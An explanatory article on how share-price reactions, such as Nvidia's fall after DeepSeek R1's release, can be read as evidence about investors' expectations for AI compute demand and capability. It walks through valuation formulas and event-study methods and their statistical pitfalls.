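# What stock market reactions reveal about expectations for AI capability and compute

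## How can a share price contain a forecast about AI?

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training and running AI models, fell 17% after investors focused on DeepSeek R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. In July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of AI models, fell 35% over two trading days when a rival, Moonshot AI, released a strong model called Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026), measures both falls between closing prices.

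Investors, economists and people who forecast AI treat such moves as evidence about expectations. A fall in Nvidia's shares might mean investors now expect the industry to buy less compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A fall in Zhipu's shares might mean they expect Zhipu to lose customers. Whether either interpretation is right depends on what a share price is and which part of AI each company earns money from.

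### What a share is worth

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever a company eventually pays out of its profits. A payment due in ten years is worth less than the same payment today, because an investor could earn a return on the money in the meantime and because the later payment may never arrive. So investors shrink each expected payment according to how long they must wait for it, and add up the results:

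P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here P is today's price, D₁ is the payment per share that investors expect in one year, D₂ is the payment they expect in two years, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require to hold a share with that much risk. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, traces this valuation method to work John Burr Williams published in 1938. If the payments grow forever at a constant yearly rate g that is smaller than r, the sum simplifies to P = D₁/(r − g), which finance textbooks call the Gordon growth formula.

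If investors expect an imaginary chipmaker to pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, expect the dividend to grow by 6% a year, and require a return of 10%, the share is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.06), or $125. If news then persuades them that growth will be 5% instead, the share is worth 5/(0.10 − 0.05), or $100. It loses a fifth of its value even though the company's current sales have not changed. A change of one percentage point in growth or in the required return can move a valuation by as much as 10 to 20%, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *11.2 Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*.

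About $39 of that $125 comes from the first ten years of payments, and the rest comes from later ones. If the chipmaker cancelled next year's payment and then carried on as before, the share would lose only $4.55, less than 4%. A 17% fall in a day is therefore hard to explain by one bad year. Either investors now expect lower profits for many years, or the discount rate has risen.

For a young company the weight sits further out still. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported. Yet on its first day of trading, in November 2026, buyers briefly paid a price that put the whole company above $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nobody pays that for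 this year's results. (Many technology companies pay no dividend at all, and analysts then put forecasts of profit or cash flow in place of D. The arithmetic is the same.)

If the chipmaker's expected growth stays at 6% but the return investors require rises from 10% to 11%, the price is again $100. A fall in the price therefore cannot by itself show whether investors expect less profit or require a higher return, perhaps because interest rates rose or the business now looks riskier.

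### Why only surprises should move the price

Suppose an AI developer will release a model tomorrow. Investors think a share in the company is worth $130 if the model is strong and $105 if it disappoints, and they put the chance of a strong model at 80%. Today they will pay about 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 105, which is $125. The share will then rise 4% if the model is strong and fall 16% if it disappoints. If investors had been certain of a strong model, the share would already have traded at $130, and the release of a strong model would not have changed the price because the news was already "priced in", as traders call it.

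A price change therefore reflects how much news differs from what investors expected. A modest model that contradicts their beliefs can move prices much more than an important one they saw coming. To infer the model's importance from the 4%, an analyst would need to know the 80%, which investors do not publish.

The forecast in a share price comes from many people. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, described an economy's central problem as using knowledge scattered among many people, and argued that prices do much to solve it. In a stock market, that knowledge might be a data-centre contractor's order book, an engineer's experience with a new model, or a fund's estimate of chip output. The economist John Cochrane explained in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that traders with evidence that a share is worth more than its price buy it,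 which pushes the price up until they can no longer profit from that evidence. Unlike people who answer surveys about the future of AI, traders lose money if they are wrong, and those who commit more money have more effect on the price.

The efficient-market hypothesis is the strong form of this idea. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He separated three versions by the information they cover:

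- In the weak form, nobody can beat the market systematically by studying past prices.
- In the semi-strong form, nobody can do so with any public information, such as company accounts or a published benchmark score.
- In the strong form, even private information gives no advantage.

If the semi-strong form holds, prices should jump when news becomes public and then show no predictable drift. Much evidence fits this prediction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, reproduces a study of 88 American companies that announced they would begin paying dividends. Their shares rose about 5% around the announcement, after allowing for the market's movement, and did not move significantly in the twelve trading days before or after. The best-known exception is that shares tend to keep drifting in the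 same direction after surprising earnings reports.

The efficient market hypothesis requires investors to use all available information, but they can still be wrong about the future. As Cochrane remarks, an efficient market "is not supposed to be clairvoyant". Fama called it an extreme null hypothesis that he did not expect to be literally true. The hypothesis cannot be exactly true, because if prices already contained all information, investors would gain nothing by gathering it and would have no reason to do so.

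The strong form of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect even inside information, has the least support of the three. Cochrane notes that prices usually react sharply when inside information comes out, so they cannot have fully reflected it beforehand. Staff at an AI developer may know how well a model performs weeks or months before its release, so the company's share price at best summarises what outsiders know.

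### Who earns what along the AI supply chain

*The AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, divides the AI industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large, general-purpose models) and applications. For interpreting share prices, it helps to split hardware into its separate businesses and add electricity.

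Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu train AI models and sell access to them. A frontier model is one of the most capable available when it is released. Some developers keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, although the training data and methods may stay secret.

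Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent), own data centres and rent out compute. They fill the data centres with processors from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Most chip designers own no factories, so they send their designs to manufacturers, mainly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Each AI processor also needs fast memory beside it, which comes from Micron in the United States and from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The power suppliers are Vistra and Constellation Energy, which sell electricity, and GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment.

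Each of these layers has had large listed companies since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. But the large listed model developers were groups such as Alphabet, for which selling AI models is one business among many. The leading specialists, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private for nearly the whole period. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and on 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put OpenAI's listing in the first half of 2027. Zhipu and its Chinese competitor MiniMax were not yet listed when DeepSeek R1 appeared. By the time of Kimi K3, they were listed and among the few pure-play AI model companies, meaning listed companies whose value depends almost entirely on that one business.

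Before Anthropic's listing, investors had only indirect evidence of how the market valued OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon had invested in both, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, but as Taboga points out, those stakes were a small part of very large businesses. Cryptocurrency exchanges offered futures contracts tied to the two developers, but these were thinly traded. Funding rounds also put a value on private companies, but only rarely, whereas a listed share would have had a new price every few seconds. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 and had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion by December. So for most of these four years, prices showed much more about chip demand than about which American developer was ahead.

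The same piece of news should affect profits differently at each layer.

| Layer | A more capable model | A cheaper way to build or run models | One more strong developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Up for its maker, down for close rivals | Costs fall, but so do prices if rivals can copy the method | Down, most for those with little else to sell |
| Cloud companies | Up if customers use more AI | Depends on how much use grows | Up from a new tenant, down from stakes in older developers |
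| Chip designers, factories and memory makers | Up, above all if extra compute produced the gain | Down if use grows slowly, up if it grows fast | Up if the newcomer buys their chips |
| Power suppliers | Up if data centres expand | The same as for chips | Up if total use rises |

More efficient methods can raise or lower total demand for compute. Suppose a new technique halves the compute that each task needs. If people respond by running 50% more tasks, total demand falls by a quarter. If they run three times as many, it rises by half. Economists call the second outcome, in which more efficient use of a resource increases the total consumed, the Jevons paradox. So when a chipmaker's share price falls on news of such a technique, investors believe both that the saving is real and that use will not grow enough to make up for it, and they can be wrong about either.

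Open-weight releases strengthen the effect of competition. Taboga observes that if anyone may run a model, no single vendor sets its price, and the cost of renting chips limits what a seller can charge. That is bad for a developer with nothing else to offer, but a company that uses AI in its own products might benefit.

News about AI usually affects several expectations at once. DeepSeek R1 was capable, cheap and made by a serious new competitor, so a single company's share price could not show which of these worried investors. Comparing companies across the layers of the AI supply chain is more informative. A fall confined to model developers suggests fear of competition, while one that extends from chips to electricity suggests fear of weaker demand for compute. On the day Nvidia lost 17%, the power company Vistra lost more than 28% (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*). The comparison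 works best with specialised companies, but the largest American technology companies are active in every layer, according to a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Jon Frost, Kumar Rishabh and Vatsala Shreeti, summarised in Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. Alphabet, for example, builds models, rents out data centres and designs chips, so a cheaper training method could help one of its businesses while hurting another.

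Government export controls are another source of news about this supply chain. They forbid the sale of certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. Tighter controls should reduce American chip designers' sales and leave Chinese developers short of compute, while Chinese chip designers gain customers who can no longer buy from Nvidia. The controls may also push Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Some technical commentators credited part of DeepSeek R1's efficiency to engineering under that pressure.

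### Forecasts or stories

People who study these moves mostly hope to learn about three things. The first is demand for compute. Chipmakers, memory makers and power suppliers earn more when the industry builds more data centres, so their share prices should track expectations of how much it will build. The second is the spread of capability, or how soon other developers can match a frontier model and at what cost. The third is competitive position, meaning which companies will keep the profits once several of them sell similar products.

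A rival view is that share prices mostly reflect the stories investors tell one another. The best-known evidence for it concerns how much prices vary. If a price is a rational forecast of future payments, it should vary less than the value those payments turn out to have, because a forecast leaves out what nobody could foresee. In 1981 Robert Shiller compared the two for American shares from 1871 to 1979 and found that prices varied far more than the discounted dividends that followed. Critics disputed his statistics, but in 1987 he and John Campbell reached the same result with methods that met the objection. The finding does not prove that investors were irrational, because Shiller's original calculation held the discount rate constant, and some of the excess movement may come from changes in the return investors require. But such changes also make it hard to read a forecast of AI from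 a share price, because they can move the price even when expectations about AI stay the same.

Financial commentators make the problem worse, because they can find a plausible reason for any fall by the evening. Cochrane, a defender of efficient markets, complains in his Chicago Booth essay that too much finance is "ex post storytelling". Attributing Nvidia's fall to DeepSeek's R1 model invites the same suspicion, because DeepSeek had published R1 on 20 January 2025, a week before the shares fell. Adoption figures and outside analyses of the model circulated during that week, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that its low cost was real. They may also have reacted only once everyone else was talking about it.

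## How does an event study measure the reaction to AI news?

Economists measure the reaction to news with an event study, which compares how prices moved around the date of the news with an estimate of how they would have moved without it. They must also decide which days to count, since a reaction can come late, as when Nvidia's shares fell a week after R1 came out. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 and fell in 26. Later researchers removed the movement of the whole market before making such comparisons.

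### From a price change to an abnormal return

The analyst first chooses an event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. The window usually includes the day after the announcement, because news often comes out after the stock market closes.

Next, the analyst uses earlier prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market. MacKinlay gives the example of using the 120 trading days before the event window. The event itself stays out of this estimation period, since it would otherwise distort the picture of normal behaviour. To the earlier days the analyst fits a straight line, the market model:

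R = a + bRₘ + e

R is the share's return on a given day, and Rₘ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies. The number a is the share's average return on days when the index does not move. The number b, called beta, is how far the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%. The remainder, e, comes from the company's own news and from chance.

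The abnormal return is the actual return on the event day minus the return that the line predicts:

AR = R − (a + bRₘ)

If the window covers several days, the analyst adds up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return. A share with abnormal returns of −3% on one day and +1% on the next has a cumulative abnormal return of −2%.

Whether an abnormal return of −2% is unusual depends on how much the share usually moves for reasons unrelated to the market. The analyst therefore divides the abnormal return by the standard deviation of e over the estimation period, which is roughly the size of a typical remainder. If the remainders follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, chance alone produces a ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally call such a result statistically significant. For a window of k days, the analyst divides the total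 abnormal return by the daily standard deviation times √k.

MacKinlay demonstrates the method on 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. In 189 of them, earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and the shares had an average abnormal return of 0.965% on the day of the announcement. A return of that size is small for any one share, but chance variation in an average over 189 announcements is about 0.1%, and the average return is more than 9 times as large.

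The method also rarely finds a reaction when there was none. In *Using Daily Stock Returns*, Brown and Warner (1985) drew 250 samples of 50 American shares and gave each share a random "event" date. A test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raised them in 4.4% of the samples. When they added an artificial 1% to each share's return on its event date, the test detected it in 80% of the samples.

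### Nvidia on 27 January 2025

Taboga reports that Nvidia fell 17.0% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, but doesn't adjust Nvidia's return for the market. To illustrate the adjustment with round numbers, we can assume that Nvidia's beta was 2, a was zero, and the standard deviation of its daily remainder was 2.5%. The market model then predicts a fall of 2 × 1.5%, or 3.0%. The abnormal return is −14.0%, which is 5.6 standard deviations.

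But Nvidia was itself a large part of the index. If it made up 6.5% of the S&P 500, its 17% fall took about 1.1 percentage points (0.065 × 17) off the index, nearly three quarters of the total decline. The other companies together fell only about 0.4%.

| | Whole S&P 500 | S&P 500 without Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the index | −1.5% | −0.4% |
| Predicted return for Nvidia (beta of 2) | −3.0% | −0.8% |
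| Actual return for Nvidia | −17.0% | −17.0% |
| Abnormal return | −14.0% | −16.2% |
| Abnormal return in standard deviations | −5.6 | −6.5 |

The usual adjustment therefore subtracts part of the reaction it should measure, and here it understates the abnormal return by about two percentage points. Removing Nvidia from the index does not fully solve this, because the index still contains other chip companies and power suppliers that fell on the same news. An analyst could instead use only companies with no link to AI, such as food manufacturers, as the benchmark, but their shares are a poor guide to how a chipmaker's would have moved without the news.

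The assumed beta matters less in this case, because a true beta of 1.5 would change the abnormal return by only 0.75 points. But *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) warns that sharp market movements amplify small errors in beta. On a day when the index falls 6%, the same error would shift Nvidia's abnormal return by three points, more than its assumed daily standard deviation. The paper's suggested alternatives include a synthetic control, a mix of other shares chosen because together they tracked the company closely before the event. This method also requires shares that the news did not affect.

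### What one event can establish

If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a deviation of 5.6 standard deviations would occur about once in 50 million days. Brown and Warner found that real shares have extreme days far more often. Averaging across 50 companies largely removes the problem, but a study of one company on one day can't do this. *Valid Inference in Single Firm, Single Event Studies* (2013) finds that the standard test performs poorly in such cases and recommends comparing the event day directly with the abnormal returns of earlier days. If Nvidia's −14% was lower than all of the previous 120, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 121. This is far less extreme than one in 50 million, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about how often extreme returns occur.

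Both tests still use the share's past movements to define what is normal. Elsas and Schoch (2019), in *Single Firm / Single Event-Analyses*, note that a study of one company and one event has no other basis for judging significance. If the share has since become more volatile, ordinary movements will look like reactions. When Brown and Warner doubled the variance of returns on the event day without adding an average effect, the false alarm rate rose from 4.4% to 12%.

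A single event can show that Nvidia had an exceptional day but not why, because the calculation gives −14% whatever caused the fall. To attribute the fall to DeepSeek, an analyst needs other evidence, such as the time of day when prices moved, which other companies' shares fell, and what else investors learned that weekend.

A small abnormal return is even less informative. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, its return must differ from the prediction by about 4.9 percentage points to be significant in the usual test. If a new model raised the company's value by 2%, the test would detect it only about one time in eight. MacKinlay considers tests on one observation unlikely to be useful, and calculates that for shares with a standard deviation of 2%, the chance of detecting a 2% effect rises from 17% with one observation to 99% with 20 independent ones. Researchers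 therefore prefer to pool many model releases, but these are seldom independent and often hard to date.

### Leaks and early access

If share prices respond to information about a model before its release, the return on release day misses that part of the reaction. Some outsiders have usually tried a model before its developer announces it. For example, OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study of bond yields around 30 release dates, mentions this and similar cases. Investors can also anticipate the release date. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites a prediction market in which people bet on the week of GPT-5's release. Its odds began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out.

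A short window may miss a reaction that begins before the release, so Andrews and Farboodi start theirs as much as 30 trading days earlier. But each added day brings in more unrelated price movement, which makes the reaction harder to detect. When Brown and Warner placed an artificial 1% effect on an unknown day within an 11-day window, the detection rate fell from 80% to 13%. Researchers can use prediction markets to help estimate when outsiders learned the release date, but these markets are less useful for estimating when outsiders learned how good the model was.

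Anticipation also makes it harder to tell which companies gained most. Simulations in *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events* (2022) show that random movements in individual shares while investors await the event can change which companies appear to have gained or lost.

### Releases that overlap

More than half of the 30 release dates that Andrews and Farboodi list fall in 2025, compared with seven in 2024. Thirty windows of 61 trading days would cover 1,830 days if none overlapped, but the whole period has only about 800. Many days therefore belong to several windows, and a simple average would count their price movements more than once.

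A regression can divide such days between releases. Applied to a share, it would treat the abnormal return on day t as a sum:

ARₜ = α(t − τ₁) + α(t − τ₂) + … + eₜ

Here τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the dates of the releases whose windows include day t, and α(j) is the effect of a release j trading days after it, or before it if j is negative. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, so 26 February was two trading days after the first release and one before the second. If each window covered only two trading days either side of a release, the regression would model that day's return as α(2) + α(−1) plus random variation. With windows of 61 days, four more releases on the list would each add a term. The regression can estimate α(2) and α(−1) separately because other releases had no close neighbour. Adding up the α values gives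 the cumulative effect. Björkegren, who uses this approach for 47 releases, also includes a constant so that a steady trend in prices is not counted as a reaction.

The method assumes that effects add up and that every release follows the same pattern. Neither assumption is very plausible if one release is a minor update and another shocks the industry. Andrews and Farboodi concede that if releases differ, the estimate for one day may include effects from another day, but they consider this better than ignoring the overlap.

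Ordinary significance tests also become unreliable when event windows share days, because they treat each event as separate evidence. Andrews and Farboodi avoid this problem with a permutation test. They draw random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year as in the real list, and rerun the regression as if models had come out on those days. They repeat this 5,000 times. If only 50 of the random sets produce a larger fall than the real dates do, a fall that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. They would then double that figure to 2%, because an unusually large rise would also have counted as a reaction.

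This test assumes that developers were equally likely to release their models on any trading day of the same year. But developers watch one another, and xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models between 17 and 27 February 2025. Andrews and Farboodi therefore add a second test that keeps the real spacing of the releases and shifts the price series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It allows for clustered releases, but it assumes that prices behave the same way throughout the period, which is doubtful for AI shares. It also needs 199 trading days of prices after the last release, so they had to leave out every model released after 7 July 2025.

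### Other news in the window

Google released Gemini 2.5 on 25 March 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April. On 2 April, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and share prices around the world fell sharply. A window of eight trading days on each side of either release includes that announcement. R1 and Kimi K3 were both released during earnings season, when companies report their quarterly results. Taboga notes that in the days around Kimi K3's release, there was also a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

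Taboga argues that a share's total fall does not set even an upper limit on the loss caused by the model, because good news in the same window could have offset part of that loss.

Shortening the window excludes some of the other news, but it works only if investors react at once, and they took a week to react to R1. Using hourly or minute-by-minute prices adds complications, and MacKinlay thought the net benefit unclear. Pooling releases also helps, because unrelated news should push prices up around some and down around others, so its effects tend to cancel in the average. With only 30 dates, though, one tariff shock can dominate that average. Andrews and Farboodi test for this by dropping up to three releases at a time and checking whether their result holds.

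An analyst can also compare companies within a single event. If news about a cheap model caused a market fall, the stocks of companies that depend heavily on AI spending should have fallen further than the rest. To test this, the analyst can regress companies' returns that day on a measure of their exposure, such as the share of their sales that goes to data centres. The comparison removes anything that affects all companies equally, including any such effect of the AI news itself.

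*Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily this design misleads. It compares the returns of companies that invest heavily with those of companies that do not on three days in 2019: the day the United States and China reached a tentative trade agreement, the day the British parliament voted against leaving the European Union without a deal, and the day of a lunar eclipse. Returns differed significantly on all three days, and on 49% of all trading days that year, because there is nearly always some news that affects heavy investors differently. AI companies have much in common besides AI, including high valuations and sensitivity to interest rates, so the same problem should arise with them.

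Cohn and colleagues recommend running the same regression on many days before the event (they use 199 earlier periods) and checking whether the event day stands out. By that standard, none of the three days in 2019 was unusual. An analyst can use this comparison to tell whether heavily exposed companies had an exceptional day relative to others, but not to separate the effects of two pieces of AI news that arrive together.

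### Twenty AI shares are not twenty observations

Shares in AI companies often rise and fall together, even on days without important news. If shares in 20 AI companies all fall when a cheap model appears, the falls should therefore not be counted as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Subtracting the movement of the broad market does not remove the movement these shares have in common as members of one industry.

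If each of n companies has abnormal returns with standard deviation s, and the average correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of their average abnormal return is:

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 20 companies and no correlation, the bracket equals 1. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, it equals 6.7, and the 20 companies provide about as much information as three independent ones. *Event Study Testing with Cross-sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns* (Kolari and Pynnönen, 2010) found that even low correlations cause serious errors when all the companies share one event date. An earlier version, *Event-Study Methodology*, calculated that with a correlation of only 0.05, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 10% of the time with 10 companies and more than 40% of the time with 100.

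A simple form of their correction divides the test ratio by the square root of the bracket. For the 20 AI companies, this reduces an apparently decisive ratio of 4 to about 1.5, which is not significant. The correction uses the correlation from the days before the event, so it will be too small if shares move together more closely during a sell-off. Testing the return of a single portfolio of the companies also accounts for the correlation, but both methods give the analyst evidence from only one date.

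### Dates and companies chosen with hindsight

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, when American stock markets were closed for a public holiday. A researcher who had decided in advance to measure the first two trading days after the release would have missed the crash on 27 January. Measuring the first five, 21 to 27 January, would have captured it, but with more noise. If Nvidia's abnormal returns on the other four days cancelled out, the cumulative abnormal return would still be −14%, but its standard deviation would rise from 2.5% to 5.6%, and the ratio of the return to its standard deviation would shrink from −5.6 to −2.5.

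Analysts choose 27 January because they know what happened that day, which makes the result look more significant than it is. A researcher who tests five ordinary days has about a 23% chance of finding a significant price move on at least one of them. Choosing Nvidia creates the same problem, since the company gets so much attention partly because its shares have moved so much.

Researchers can guard against this by fixing a rule for selecting events and applying it to every case. Andrews and Farboodi include major updates to the main models of four developers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which appeared most consistently near the top of a public ranking. A rule written in 2025 still benefits from knowing which developers turned out to matter, and this one leaves out DeepSeek, so the most famous market reaction to an AI model is missing from their main list. (They also report a version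 that adds DeepSeek and Meta.)

Testing many assets makes it more likely that some results will look significant by chance. Testing twenty shares over three windows gives 60 tests, and about three of them should look significant at the 5% level even if AI news has no effect. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the largest effect among all the bonds they test with the largest effect in each set of fake dates. Such a correction can't account for tests that researchers don't disclose.

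## How is a price move turned into a forecast of compute or capability?

An event study produces a number such as −14%, or the equivalent loss in dollars. To infer a belief about AI from that number, an analyst must estimate how expected profits changed, then what that change implies about sales of chips or models, and then what those sales imply about how much compute the industry will run or what AI will be able to do. Each step requires assumptions that the share price doesn't provide.

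### Lower profits, slower growth or a higher discount rate

For a whole company, the Gordon growth formula becomes V = CF/(r − g). V is the company's market value, and CF is next year's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. If r − g is 4%, the company is worth 25 times its cash flow. A 17% fall in market value could mean that investors expect cash flow to be 17% lower in every future year. It could also mean that r − g has risen from 4% to about 4.8%. In that case, investors expect growth to be 0.8 percentage points slower or require a return that much higher. Or they may expect a temporary loss worth more than four years of cash flow at its current level (0.17 × 25).

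Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025 took about $590 billion off its market value. Spread evenly over five years, that is $118 billion a year in lost cash flow, or $156 billion a year if investors discount at 10%. The second figure is about two and a half times Nvidia's free cash flow in the financial year that had ended the day before, which was about $61 billion. Even if investors had expected cash flow to double at once and stay there, and R1 had persuaded them that Nvidia would generate nothing for five years, the loss at the same discount rate would be only about $460 billion. So unless investors had expected cash flow to grow very steeply, the fall must reflect changed beliefs about the more distant future or about the discount rate, r.

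The constant-growth formula fits Nvidia badly, though. Nvidia's cash flow was only 1.7% of its market value of about $3.5 trillion, so with a required return of 10%, the formula implies growth of more than 8% a year forever. No company can outgrow the economy indefinitely. Investors presumably expected some years of very fast growth and then a slowdown. Under this formula, a rise in r − g of only about a third of a percentage point would cut the price by 17%.

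Economists call a change in expected payments profit news (or cash-flow news) and a change in the required return discount-rate news. Andrews and Farboodi study government bonds partly because a bond's payments are fixed, so its price reflects only discount-rate news, while a share price reflects both kinds. Comparing companies also helps separate the two. On the day Nvidia fell 17%, the rest of the S&P 500 fell only about 0.4%, whereas a higher required return across the whole economy would have hurt every company whose profits lie far in the future. The remaining explanations are lower expected profits at Nvidia, or a higher required return for AI companies because their business looked riskier.

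Even lower profits do not necessarily mean less compute. Suppose Nvidia keeps 55 cents of every dollar of sales as profit. If competition forced it to cut its prices by a little over 9% and it sold the same number of chips, its profit would fall by 17%, but its customers would get the same amount of compute for less money. To infer a smaller quantity of compute from the fall, an analyst has to assume that Nvidia's prices and market share hold steady, and also estimate how much more compute people buy when it gets cheaper.

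### Correcting for what investors already expected

Suppose a company is worth V₁ if some event happens and V₀ if it does not, and investors give the event a probability p. Before the event, the company is worth pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀. When the event happens, its value moves to V₁, so:

observed move = (1 − p) × (V₁ − V₀)

The difference V₁ − V₀ is the full effect of the event, and p is the probability investors gave it beforehand. If they had seen a 20% chance that someone would soon find a much cheaper way to build a capable model, Nvidia's loss of $590 billion was 80% of the full effect, so the full effect was about $740 billion. If they had seen a 50% chance, the full effect was $1.18 trillion.

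News rarely settles a question. After R1, investors still did not know how much the model had cost to build or whether others could repeat the result. If news raises the probability of an outcome from p to q, the observed price move is (q − p) times the outcome's full effect. If R1 raised the probability from 20% to 50%, the full effect would be almost $2 trillion, more than half of Nvidia's value at the time.

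The same arithmetic makes small reactions hard to interpret. If a developer's shares rise 1% when it releases a strong model that investors had considered 95% likely, the model is worth about 20% of the company's value. If investors had considered it only 10% likely, it is worth about 1.1%. The correction also depends on investors having responded sensibly, because dividing by 1 − p magnifies the error if they panicked.

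### From a company's value to its future sales

Analysts can avoid the problem of surprise by starting from the level of a share price, which reflects everything investors expect, and calculating what future sales would justify it. Trefis' *Nvidia Stock* (2026) put Nvidia's value in June 2026 at $5.1 trillion, or 32.1 times its yearly earnings, which implies earnings of about $159 billion. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year, Nvidia pays out almost nothing for five years, and by 2031 it is valued like an ordinary large company, at 20 times its earnings. Its value must then grow to $8.2 trillion (5.1 × 1.1⁵), which requires a yearly profit of about $410 billion. If profit is 55% of sales, Nvidia must sell about $750 billion of products a year.

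Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Implied yearly sales in 2031 |
|---|---|
| As above | $750 billion |
| Profit is 40% of sales | $1,030 billion |
| Company is worth 25 times earnings in 2031 | $600 billion |
| Investors require 13% a year | $850 billion |

Analysts expected Nvidia's sales to reach $391 billion in the financial year ending in January 2027 and as much as $710 billion the year after, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue* (2026). On the first set of assumptions, the June 2026 price required hardly any growth beyond the $710 billion forecast. That price is consistent with investors doubting the forecast, but also with them believing it and expecting profit margins to shrink or sales to fall back afterwards.

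Professional valuation models differ even more. The Information reported in 2026 that HOLT, a model owned by the bank UBS, valued Nvidia at $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion. Anyone who trusted HOLT would conclude that investors were extremely pessimistic about Nvidia's future.

In May 2024, the writer Benjamin Todd made an early attempt to extend this kind of calculation from chips to AI software in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (Todd, 2024). He estimated that Nvidia's market value made sense if yearly sales of AI chips rose above $180 billion and then grew at an average rate, reaching about $200 billion by 2027. Other hardware and electricity would add about 80% to the cost of the chips, bringing the total to $360 billion, and the companies running AI software would spend at least another 40% on staff. AI software would therefore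 have to bring in about $500 billion a year to avoid losses, or $800 billion to earn normal profits. Todd argued that revenue would have to reach this level before 2028 because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years.

Readers objected to the word "implies". Wayne Chang pointed out that a market value doesn't show when profits will arrive, so the same price could fit $180 billion of sales in 2027 or in 2035. Another reader, writing as Grayden, thought Todd could claim only that such revenues were consistent with the price. Todd accepted that other scenarios would fit, but replied that the broad conclusion held under plausible changes to the assumptions. For example, Nvidia's profit margin was already very high, and if it fell, sales would have to be even larger.

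The chip part of the estimate was too low. Todd's scenario had the market reaching about $200 billion only by 2027, but the growth rate that 24/7 Wall St. gives implies that Nvidia sold about $216 billion of products, mostly for AI, in the year to January 2026. Stock analysts' forecast for that Nvidia financial year was even lower, at $138 billion, according to Chang, who warned that such forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

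Higher chip sales also raise the software revenue needed to pay for them. By Todd's ratios, the $391 billion of chip sales that analysts expected for the following year would require nearly $1 trillion of software revenue over the chips' working life. Whether customers would pay that much was still unproven in 2026. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast and made up a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

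### Productivity gains implied by share prices and investment

The share prices of companies that use AI may also reflect investors' beliefs about how useful it is. Suppose a company worth $10 billion spends $300 million a year on software engineers. If r − g is 4%, the present value of its future spending on engineers is $7.5 billion. An AI tool that permanently cut the cost of the same work by 4% would save $300 million in present value, or 3% of the company's value. So if news about AI raised its shares by 3% more than those of an otherwise identical company without engineers, an analyst could infer an expected productivity gain of 4%.

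In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) use share prices to estimate productivity gains in software engineering and their effect on the whole economy. They measure how strongly each company's shares move with an index of AI shares and use this to infer the productivity gain investors expect, according to a summary in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026). An advantage is that the estimate can include gains that investors expect but nobody can yet observe.

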